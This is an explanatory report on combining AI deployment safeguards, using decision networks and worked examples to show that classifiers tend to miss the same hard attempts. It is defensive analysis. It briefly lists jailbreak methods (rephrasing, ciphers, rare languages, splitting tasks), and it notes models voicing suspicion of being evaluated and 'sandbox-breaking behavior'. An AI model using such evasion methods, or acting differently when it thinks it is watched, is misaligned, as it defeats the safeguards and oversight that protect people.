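# Choosing among combined AI deployment safeguards under deep uncertainty

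## The choice and the ideas it rests on

A deployment safeguard is any measure meant to stop a deployed AI system from causing or assisting a given harm, such as a break-in to a company's network or the creation of a biological weapon. Developers of large AI models seldom rely on one. They train the model to refuse, put filters around it, check who its users are and have people investigate suspicious activity. Before each release, they have to decide which of these measures to combine. Every measure lets some harmful attempts through, costs money, causes delay and leaves some legitimate requests unanswered. Choosing a combination is thus a decision under uncertainty, a kind of problem that decision analysts have studied since the 1960s. This choice is awkward because safeguards can fail on the same attempts, and experts cannot agree on how often they do.

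### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably before releasing it. Such training helps, but users still get around it by rephrasing a request, putting it in cipher or in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

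Classifiers are separate from the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests during an interaction. Some classifiers check the user's prompts and others check the model's outputs. In Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the classifiers block penetration testing (trial break-ins to find a system's weak points), exploit writing and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When they block a request, a different Claude model answers it.

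Account vetting bases access on who the user is. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone may use Fable, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

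Human review is the slowest of the four. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one form of it, a monitoring service for business customers. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many requests, each of which may seem harmless alone, and pass flagged cases to a security team. People cannot check every exchange in a chat service with millions of users. Reviewers also tend to trust the automated system more than they should, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who opens a case the next morning may end a campaign but be too late to stop its first attempt.

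### False refusals

A false refusal is a legitimate request that the safeguards block or leave unanswered. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Claude Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at its launch in June 2026, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An update in August cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The users who benefited included people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

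Fable 5.1, released in September, was more capable at cybersecurity, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model records a decision to keep a wider safety margin and continue blocking some benign uses while the classifiers were being worked on. Help Net Security reported that blocks then fell by about 55% in early testing of Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic judged the safeguards to be as robust as before.

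However, none of these figures is a rate of false refusals. A count of blocks includes both correct and mistaken ones, and a user whose question goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is also not fixed, because better engineering can improve both at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also refuses fewer harmless ones. At release, though, a developer has to work with its existing classifiers, and a stricter setting will generally turn away more legitimate users.

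### Defence in depth

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers deploy several together. The resulting set is a combination, and engineers call the strategy defence in depth. Similarly, vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect, but together they cut infections considerably. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that developers were adopting this strategy to limit the impact of individual failures, spreading safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes layered mitigations as typical practice, and adds that some mitigations make a system less useful.

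OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is the fullest recent account from a developer of how it combines safeguards. The company organises its protections in four layers, so that when one fails the others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. During training, when staff are less sure of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it will behave as its developer intends), they rely more on monitoring and on sandboxing (cutting the model off from outside systems). As more people gain access, alignment and controls on the whole system matter more. OpenAI concluded from a July 2026 incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. At each stage it now asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

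It is right to assess the combination of safeguards as a whole, since an attacker faces all of them together. It is much less clear how a developer should do this from evidence about the individual safeguards. Any combination also has limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) adopts the defence-in-depth model and concludes from the growth in incidents that preventing harm is not enough, so societies must also prepare for failures. That preparation matters when choosing safeguards too, because the damage from a successful attack depends partly on how well everyone else can absorb it.

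### Three safeguards and the multiplication argument

A small example makes the problem exact. A developer is considering three safeguards, A, B and C. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Safeguard | What it is | Miss rate | Cost per serious attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Classifier on prompts | 0.11 | 3 |
| B | Classifier on outputs | 0.10 | 3 |
| C | Account vetting | 0.20 | 12 |

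The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard fails to stop when used alone. A harmful attempt that gets through causes a loss of 1,000, in the same units as the costs. All figures are per serious attempt, meaning a real effort to obtain the harmful result. A classifier also runs on ordinary traffic, so its cost per serious attempt is its total cost over some period, including false refusals, divided by the number of serious attempts in that period.

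The developer needs to know a combination's joint miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that every safeguard in it fails to stop. The usual justification for stacking safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. A misses 11% of attempts and B misses 10%, so together they should miss 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.011, or about 1 in 90. By this reasoning, adding C, which misses 20%, would lower the joint miss rate to 0.0022, or about 1 in 450, so three mediocre safeguards would together make a very good one.

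The argument skips a step. What always holds is

P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Multiplying the two miss rates replaces the last term with B's overall miss rate, 0.10. Out of 10,000 serious attempts, A misses 1,100. The multiplication is correct only if B misses 110 of those 1,100, the same proportion that it misses among all 10,000. The attempts that got past A would then have to be no harder for B than attempts in general. But they are a selected group that A has already failed to recognise, and the skill or disguise that defeated A may well help against B.

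Multiplying the miss rates also depends on other conditions that are easy to overlook. Both rates must describe the same population of attempts, so multiplying a rate for A from one test set by a rate for B from another does not give a meaningful result. The attacker must not learn from being blocked and return with a method that works against both classifiers. With a third safeguard, C, independence between each pair is not enough, because C must also have a miss rate of 0.20 on the attempts that get past both A and B.

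If the conditions fail, the individual miss rates put only wide bounds on the joint miss rate of A and B. It could be zero, if no attempt gets past both, or as high as 0.10, if every attempt that gets past B also gets past A. Expected harm per serious attempt could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100, whereas multiplication gives 11. For a developer who already has B, adding A at a cost of 3 would cut expected harm from 100 to 11 if multiplication is valid, but would not reduce it at all if every attempt that gets past B also gets past A. Whether C is worth its much higher cost also depends on how many attempts get past both A and B.

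Safeguards A and B may also fail together less often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, for example if a team builds B specifically to catch what A misses. But researchers who have tested AI safeguards side by side have found them failing together, so it would be imprudent to assume such an advantage. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the principle behind stacking: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." In engineering, redundancy requires that the spare not break for the same reason as the part it replaces.

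### Conditional independence

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The multiplication argument depends on this strong property. A weaker property, conditional independence, is often easier to defend. Two events are conditionally independent given a third fact if, once that fact is known, learning about one does not change the probability of the other.

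Suppose that one harmful attempt in five is in cipher, and that two classifiers, separate from A and B, each catch every attempt in plain language and miss half of those in cipher. Among ciphered attempts, whether one classifier misses does not depend on whether the other does. Each classifier's miss rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.01. The true joint rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times as high. The misses are conditionally independent given whether the attempt is in cipher, but they are not independent overall, because a miss by the first classifier means the attempt is in cipher, which raises the second's chance of missing it from 0.10 to 0.5. Someone who measured only the two miss rates could not detect this dependence.

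The developer can therefore multiply within each group of attempts, even where multiplying would be wrong for all the attempts taken together. This requires identifying the groups and correctly tracking the figures for each.

### Bayesian networks and decision networks

A Bayesian network does the bookkeeping. It is a graph of uncertain quantities with a probability table for each, which together give the probability of every joint outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the name in 1985 and gave the subject its classic treatment in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Each quantity is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it directly, and the table for a node lists its probabilities for every state of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

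P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

In the cipher case, one node represents whether the attempt is in cipher, and arrows run from it to two other nodes, one for each classifier's miss. No arrow joins the two misses because they are assumed to be conditionally independent given the cipher node, and whoever draws the graph has to defend that assumption. The multiplication argument is also a Bayesian network, but with no arrows. Using the cipher network greatly reduces how many numbers are needed. For ten such classifiers and the cipher node, a complete list of joint outcomes would require 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 probabilities, while the network requires 21. The network also allows inference against the direction of the arrows. After the first classifier misses, the probability of cipher rises from 0.2 to 1, and the probability that the second classifier misses rises from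 0.10 to 0.5.

A decision network is a Bayesian network with added nodes for choices and for losses. Its other name, influence diagram, comes from the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson, whose essay *Influence Diagrams* (1981) appeared some years before Pearl's book. Analysts at the time mostly drew decision trees, which need a new branch for every possible outcome and soon outgrow the page. Howard and Matheson wanted a description that a computer could solve and that the people making the decision could still read. In the example with A, B and C, the choice node would list eight combinations, from no safeguards to all three, and the loss node would add up harm and cost. The figure to compare is the expected loss, which is the probability-weighted harm of a combination plus its cost:

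expected loss = 1,000 × joint miss rate + total cost of the safeguards.

For A alone this comes to 110 + 3 = 113, and for B alone to 100 + 3 = 103. Both sums use only the table of inputs. A combination of two or more safeguards also requires a joint miss rate, which the table does not give.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The formula also requires known probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for cases where probabilities can be calculated, as with dice, or estimated from long records, as in fire insurance. He called the other cases "uncertainty". *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND report by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes a more severe condition. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to outcomes, the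 probabilities in it, or the value of the outcomes.

Safeguards involve both risk and deep uncertainty. The miss rate of a prompt classifier is fairly close to risk, because a developer can run thousands of known attacks through it and count how many get past, though the result holds only for attacks like those in the test. Refusal training is harder to measure. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Failing to find a flaw is also weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a method of getting round the safeguards) in Fable 5.1, but testers with limited time or access often overlook flaws. Two competent engineers could accept every available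 measurement and still disagree about the safeguards' joint miss rate against attackers who have yet to try, because one expects attackers to adapt and the other does not. They might also disagree about how many biologists frustrated by the safeguards would be as bad as one successful attack, and no measurement of the safeguards would settle that.

Some Bayesians would object that probabilities are never missing. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in the 1950s that a person with consistent preferences among gambles already has a probability for everything, whether or not records support it. This is a good answer for a person deciding alone. It is less helpful to a company whose head of safety and head of product each hold consistent but different probabilities and have no evidence available that would bring them to agree.

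Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that planning from a single forecast under such conditions fails in one of two ways. Either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they proceed on one set of assumptions and the plan fails when events turn out otherwise. Mengesha is writing about coordination among companies, governments and infrastructure operators, but both failures could plausibly occur in a decision about a single release. A decision network lets each party enter its own probabilities into a common structure, though it does not remove the disagreement. Decision theorists have devised rules for choosing when the parties cannot agree on one set of probabilities. For A and B, the parties might agree on miss rates of 0.11 and 0.10 and on the list of costs, yet their estimates of the harm to expect with both in use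 could still differ by as much as 100 per serious attempt.

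## Setting up the decision network

A developer builds the network in six steps: choose one threat and the harm to count, list the combinations of safeguards to compare, draw a node for each quantity that matters, connect the nodes with arrows, fill in the probability tables, and compute the expected loss of each combination. The last step is easy arithmetic. The earlier choices matter more, because leaving out an arrow or using a convenient formula for a table can commit the developer to assuming that two safeguards fail independently.

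### The threat and the harm

A safeguard's miss rate depends on which attempts are counted, so each network needs a single threat scenario. A classifier that catches almost every request for a nerve-agent recipe may miss half the requests for a persuasive phishing email, and the average of those two rates would describe neither threat. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define a scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 scenarios, from which they discard the implausible ones and favour those that have been common in the past or that AI would make much worse. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) kept nine. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company through software exposed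 to the internet, steals and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom.

The developer must also choose one unit for all losses, since the network will add harm to cost. The SaferAI papers use US dollars per year for cyberattacks, and calculate

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The example with safeguards A, B and C counts losses per serious attempt, which leaves out the first two factors. This is valid only if every combination faces the same number of attempts. Strict account vetting might deter some attackers or send them to another company's model. A developer who expects this should add a node for the number of attempts and let it depend on the combination.

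### Options and nodes

Each option is a combination of safeguards, because a safeguard's value depends on which others are in place. In the example, adding A to an unprotected model cuts expected harm by 890, but adding it when B is already in place cuts expected harm by only 89 if the two fail independently. Ranking safeguards individually would mean using only one of these figures for A.

With n safeguards there are 2ⁿ combinations, so three safeguards give eight. Some may be impossible, such as human review of flagged cases without a classifier to flag them. Different settings of the same safeguard also count as separate options, since a classifier's miss rate and cost depend on how strict its threshold is.

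By convention, analysts draw decisions as rectangles, chance quantities as ovals and losses as diamonds. The example needs a decision node, D, a loss node and four chance nodes. M_A, M_B and M_C represent whether safeguards A, B and C each miss the attempt, and S represents whether the attempt gets through.

The node M_A should mean "A would miss this attempt if it were running", so that the same node works for combinations with and without A. Each node should also pass the clarity test from decision analysis, which requires that someone with full knowledge of events could say afterwards which state occurred. For example, "the classifier let this attempt through" passes the test, but "the classifier is robust" does not.

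### Arrows and what their absence means

In the example, arrows run from D and the three miss nodes to S, because an attempt gets through when every safeguard in the chosen combination misses it. Arrows also run from S and D to the loss node, because the loss is the harm plus the price of the combination. No arrows connect the miss nodes to each other.

As in any Bayesian network, the probability of a complete outcome is a product with one factor per chance node. The developer sets the decision D, so it has no probability of its own and simply appears among the conditions:

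P(M_A, M_B, M_C, S | D) = P(M_A) × P(M_B) × P(M_C) × P(S | M_A, M_B, M_C, D).

Without assuming independence, the second factor would be P(M_B | M_A) and the third P(M_C | M_A, M_B). Leaving out the arrows between the miss nodes removes those conditions. This is the same assumption as in the multiplication argument, but an engineer can now point to the missing arrows and dispute it.

In larger graphs it is harder to see which independences follow from the missing arrows. Pearl's rule for finding them is called d-separation. It involves tracing every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checking whether something blocks each path. What blocks a path depends on how the arrows meet along it:

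- **Common cause.** When arrows run from a cipher node to two misses, each miss is evidence about the other. Knowing whether the attempt was in cipher blocks the path.
- **Chain.** When an arrow runs from a miss to the attempt getting through, and another from there to the damage, the miss is evidence about the damage. Knowing whether the attempt got through blocks the path.
- **Common effect.** When arrows from two misses meet at the node for the attempt getting through, the path starts out blocked. Learning whether the attempt got through, or learning of any later consequence, opens it.

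If every path between two nodes is blocked, the nodes are independent given what is known, whatever numbers the tables contain. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow permits dependence without requiring it.

The common-effect pattern can mislead analysts. Suppose A and B are both running and fail independently, as in the example, and an analyst looks only at the attempts the pair stopped. B missed 9% of these attempts overall but none of the ones A missed, because an attempt that both missed would have got through. The two classifiers therefore appear to cover for each other, although their failures are unrelated. Looking only at blocked attempts could also hide a real tendency to fail together. To measure dependence, an analyst also needs the attempts that succeeded.

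### Filling the tables

The tables for the three miss nodes in the example are short because each requires only one safeguard's miss rate. The table for S has 64 rows, one for each pattern of misses under each combination of safeguards, but every entry is 0 or 1 and follows from a single rule.

All these chance nodes have two states, so they can't represent partial success. An output classifier might cut off an answer after the model has already given half the instructions. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in modelling each step of a cyberattack as a success or a failure. An intruder may get in but leave identifying traces, which could make later steps harder. A third state, such as "partly answered", would cover these cases, but it would also mean more probabilities to estimate. A node with three two-state parents has 8 rows in its table, while one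 with three three-state parents has 27, and someone has to estimate each row. The extra state is worth adding where a partial answer would change the loss substantially or affect what a later safeguard does.

Tables also grow with the number of parents. A node with ten two-state causes has 1,024 rows. The usual shortcut is the noisy-OR table, which needs just one number per cause. If pⱼ is the probability that cause j produces the effect on its own, then

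P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ),

with the product taken over the causes that are present. Each cause gets its own separate chance to produce the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if all of them fail. Murray and colleagues use a version of this for an attacker who can enter a system either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. With invented success rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

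A full noisy-OR table also includes a leak term for causes that nobody has listed. A leak of 0.05 would raise the figure to 0.468. The SaferAI researchers set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not listed every route. Omitting the leak lowers the estimated chance that an attack succeeds. The researchers also use an AND table, for steps that must all succeed, and one they call CHOICE, for an attacker who has several routes but can try only one.

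Noisy-OR may be reasonable for separate routes of attack, but it is misleading for safeguards because it hides the assumption that they miss independently. Suppose a developer draws a node called "attempt stopped", with an arrow from each installed safeguard, and fills its table by noisy-OR using the safeguards' catch rates. For A and B, the probability of stopping the attempt is 1 − 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.989, the same result as the multiplication argument. The drawing doesn't show the independence assumption, and it looks complete because every safeguard has its arrow. Separate miss nodes take up more space, but they let the developer draw arrows between the misses or from a common cause.

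### Sequence and time

The example treats the safeguards as working in parallel. Each miss node describes what a safeguard would do with any attempt, even if another safeguard had already blocked it. Real safeguards often work in sequence. If a prompt classifier blocks a request, the model produces no output, so the output classifier has nothing to check.

The joint miss rate is the same either way, since a harmful attempt has to get past every safeguard, but the evidence differs. In live traffic, B's record covers only attempts that got past A, so the share it misses gives the probability that B misses given that A missed. That figure is right for the combination AB but not for B alone or B with C, because without A, B would face a different and perhaps easier set of attempts.

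The SaferAI cyber models are sequential in this sense. They break an attack into necessary steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network, using a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, and multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues note that a network built this way gives the overall probability but cannot support arbitrary queries about how success at one step bears on another. Similarly, a safeguards network with only sequential figures can be used to evaluate the stack as deployed, but if a safeguard is removed, the figures for the ones behind it are no longer valid. This limits its use for comparing combinations, which mostly means removing and adding safeguards.

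A static network covers one whole attempt or one fixed period and does not model each retry separately. If 0.011 were the chance of getting past A and B with a single prompt, an attacker with fifty independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.989⁵⁰, or about 0.42. The simplest remedy is to define an attempt as the attacker's whole campaign, so that the miss rate includes retries. The example defines "serious attempt" this way, so its tables should not use miss rates measured per prompt.

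The alternative is a time-stepped network, also called a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the nodes for each attempt and adds arrows from each attempt to the next. It can represent an account that the developer closes after the third block, or an attacker who learns from a refusal. Filling in its tables requires figures for how often blocked attackers return and how much better they do when they return, which few developers have. SaferAI chose a static network covering one year for a similar reason, because data were scarce. For choosing among safeguards, time steps seem worth adding mainly when the options differ in how they treat repeat offenders, as account vetting and a classifier do.

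### How AI risk researchers use these networks

The SaferAI method has six steps. Researchers choose scenarios, break each into the factors of the annual-harm formula, and estimate those factors for a world without AI. They then pick benchmarks that indicate how capable an AI model is, ask experts how each factor would rise with the model's score, and combine the answers by simulation. Each run draws one value for every factor and computes the resulting harm. All the values in a run come from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, the simulation keeps those estimates together.

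Murray and colleagues chose Bayesian networks for the last step after considering several alternatives. They found attack trees easy to follow but poor at handling causes that several steps share. Markov models represent time explicitly but require many parameters that are seldom observed. A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a parent of several steps. When the shared cause is unknown, the methodology paper suggests copulas, functions that make separate probabilities move together by a chosen amount, but the cyber models do not use them. The researchers concede that they left out some plausible dependences. For instance, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but the models treat the number of criminals attempting it and its chance of success as unrelated.

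In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, the estimated annual harm was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. AI has improved greatly since then, so the method now matters more than the figures. Even at the time, the researchers advised against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

The cyber models leave out safeguards, which is an important omission for a developer choosing among them. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, on the grounds that determined people could still get round the protections on leading models. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker obtains such access. That probability is close to a joint miss rate, and ranking eight combinations of safeguards requires eight values of it, one for each combination. The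 two kinds of network could fit together well, with the decision network supplying the probability of access under each combination and the cyber models supplying the harm that follows.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, make the fullest general case for Bayesian networks in this field in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They object that many of the thresholds AI companies publish for dangerous capabilities are yes-or-no cut-offs that depend on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A network would replace these with probabilities. It could combine benchmark scores, trial attacks, records of real incidents and expert opinion, and its users could update it as evidence arrived and trace a worrying result back to its causes. The researchers point to fields with little data where such networks have worked, including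 the study of ship collisions and of chains of accidents in chemical plants.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that two-state nodes omit partial successes and interactions. They also note that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. A network also needs dedicated staff to review its structure and numbers regularly. This is especially demanding for a developer that releases a new model every few months, because a new safeguard or style of attack may require new arrows. Jackson and colleagues expect the first useful networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions, which suits a choice among a few safeguards for one threat.

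They hope a network could answer, among other questions, which defensive measure would reduce risk most. This is close to the developer's problem, but it concerns single measures, and the developer is choosing a combination. The two best single safeguards may stop largely the same attempts, in which case either would work better alongside a weaker safeguard that catches different ones.

Other approaches do not go as far as ranking combinations. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one for each power of ten. That is a sensible response to poor data, but in the example the joint miss rates of all three pairs would fall in the same band, between 0.01 and 0.1. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on what to measure about safeguards and what thresholds to set for a given level of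 risk. A threshold can show whether a combination is good enough to deploy, but several combinations may pass it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for prioritising mitigations. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependences between events.

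All of this work estimates or describes risk. Work that does compare actions by their losses, or rank them by how well they fit a need, mostly concerns a different choice:

- *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is probably the nearest precedent. It joins a fault tree, a diagram of how events combine to cause a disaster, to an influence diagram with decision nodes for possible interventions. Its subject is catastrophe from a future superintelligence, rather than the filters and account checks around a deployed model.
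- *SAGE* (2026) weighs losses to choose a response to each request, from a normal answer to a refusal or an internal review. The safeguards are already in place when that choice arises.
- Fernández-Martínez, Siddiqui and Daza (2026), in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems*, rank ordinary IT security tools such as firewalls by how well each suits an organisation's priorities. Their list ranks tools one by one.

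*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) compares safeguards one at a time, which leaves open how much they would reduce risk together. It applies a Bayesian model to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012 when faulty software placed a large number of unintended orders. With an assumed loss of $500 million if harm occurs, stronger human oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing would have reduced it to $45 million. Applying both improvements in the same formula gives $7.5 million, but this estimate holds only if oversight works as well on the faults that escape better testing as on faults in general. It might not, because the faults that escape could be subtle ones that a supervisor would also overlook.

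No published decision network appears to rank combinations of safeguards for a deployed AI model. The parts of such a network are all familiar, though, and a small case can be solved by hand.

### Solving the example

To solve the network, the developer sets D to each combination in turn, multiplies the loss in every possible outcome by that outcome's probability, and adds up the results. In the example this reduces to expected harm plus cost. With the miss nodes independent, the invented figures give:

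| Combination | Joint miss rate | Expected harm | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A | 0.11 | 110 | 3 | 113 |
| B | 0.10 | 100 | 3 | 103 |
| C | 0.20 | 200 | 12 | 212 |
| A and B | 0.011 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| B and C | 0.020 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A and C | 0.022 | 22 | 15 | 37 |
| A, B and C | 0.0022 | 2.2 | 18 | 20.2 |

The two classifiers, A and B, look like the best pair by a wide margin, with the lowest joint miss rate and the lowest cost. They also beat all three safeguards together, because adding account vetting would prevent a further 8.8 of expected harm at a cost of 12. A person can compare these eight combinations by eye, but a developer with twenty safeguards would need a computer to search more than a million.

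The margin over the full set is only 3.2, and changing either of two inputs could easily reverse it. If the loss from a successful attack were 1,400 instead of 1,000, all three safeguards together would be the better choice. The same would happen if the joint miss rate of A and B were above 0.015 instead of 0.011, provided C still stopped four in five of the attempts that got past both. The 0.011 figure comes entirely from the missing arrow between M_A and M_B, and it is probably too low, since *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that safeguards tend to fail on the same difficult requests.

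## Why safeguards miss the same attempts

Some attempts are much harder to recognise than others, and this variation is enough to make two safeguards fail together, even when separate teams built them and neither affects how the other works. If every attempt were equally hard to recognise, leaving out the arrow between M_A and M_B would do no harm.

### From difficulty to dependence

Suppose that 90% of the serious attempts in the example are ordinary and 10% are novel, meaning that they use a disguise the safeguards have not met before. The miss rates within each group are again invented:

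| Safeguard | Ordinary attempts (90%) | Novel attempts (10%) | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, classifier on prompts | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| B, classifier on outputs | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| C, account vetting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last column is the same as before. Assume also that the safeguards miss independently within each group. A and B then both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the ordinary attempts and 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575 of the novel ones, so

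joint miss rate of A and B = 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.3575 = 0.038.

This is about three and a half times the 0.011 that multiplication gives. Out of 10,000 attempts, A misses 450 ordinary ones and 650 novel ones, so novel attempts are a tenth of the total but 59% of what gets past A. B then misses about 22 of the 450 and 358 of the 650, so 380 attempts get past both, compared with the 110 predicted by multiplication.

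The same reasoning works with any number of groups, or with every attempt treated separately. Let a(x) be the probability that A misses attempt x, and b(x) the probability that B misses it. Reliability engineers call these difficulty functions. If the two misses are independent for any given attempt, both safeguards miss x with probability a(x) × b(x), and the joint miss rate is the average of this product over all attempts. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

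joint miss rate = A's miss rate × B's miss rate + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive when the attempts that are harder than average for A tend to be harder than average for B too. With two groups it has a simple form, the share of attempts in each group multiplied together and then by the gap in difficulty for each safeguard:

Cov(a, b) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.65 − 0.05) × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.027.

If either gap is zero, so is the covariance. C misses 20% of both groups, so multiplication still gives the right answer when C joins A or B. For the three pairs, the results are:

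| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with novel attempts | Expected loss if independent | Expected loss with novel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.011 | 0.038 | 17 | 44 |
| B and C | 0.020 | 0.020 | 35 | 35 |
| A and C | 0.022 | 0.022 | 37 | 37 |

A and B are now the worst pair instead of the best, although they have the lowest individual miss rates and cost the least. Adding C to them gives a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.038 = 0.0076, compared with 0.0022 from multiplying all three individual miss rates.

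The reversal depends on C catching novel attempts as often as ordinary ones. That is plausible for an identity check, since a new wording does not change who the user is. But people who can invent new wordings may also be good at forging credentials. If C still missed 20% of attempts overall but more than about 38% of the novel ones, A and B would again have the lowest expected loss of the three pairs.

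### Origins of the formula

The formula comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that the versions would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out what that assumption requires by treating each version as a random draw from all the programs that people might write to the same specification. If a proportion θ(x) of those programs fails on input x, two separate draws both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this is the square of the mean failure rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult, so even teams that never speak to each other will tend to write programs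 that fail on the same inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The effect is small here because the difficulty hardly varies. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while each of the others causes between 10% and 70% of possible programs to fail. A single program then fails with probability 0.0058 and a pair with probability 0.0037. If the two programs failed independently, the pair's probability would be about 0.00003. The second program removes only about a third of the failures, because nearly all of them occur on the few inputs that are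 hard for most programs. Safeguards could easily have the same problem if they catch almost everything except a few clever methods.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so a covariance replaces the variance. The covariance is negative when the attempts that are hard for one safeguard tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of all attempts are in cipher, and one classifier misses 10% of the plain attempts and 50% of the ciphered ones, while another does the reverse. Each misses 30% of attempts overall, but only 5% get past both, compared with 9% if their misses were independent.

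Developers should be slow to claim negative covariance, where the attempts one safeguard is more likely to miss are those another is more likely to catch. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) expects it to be very rare in practice. Littlewood and Miller did find it in one set of experimental programs, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

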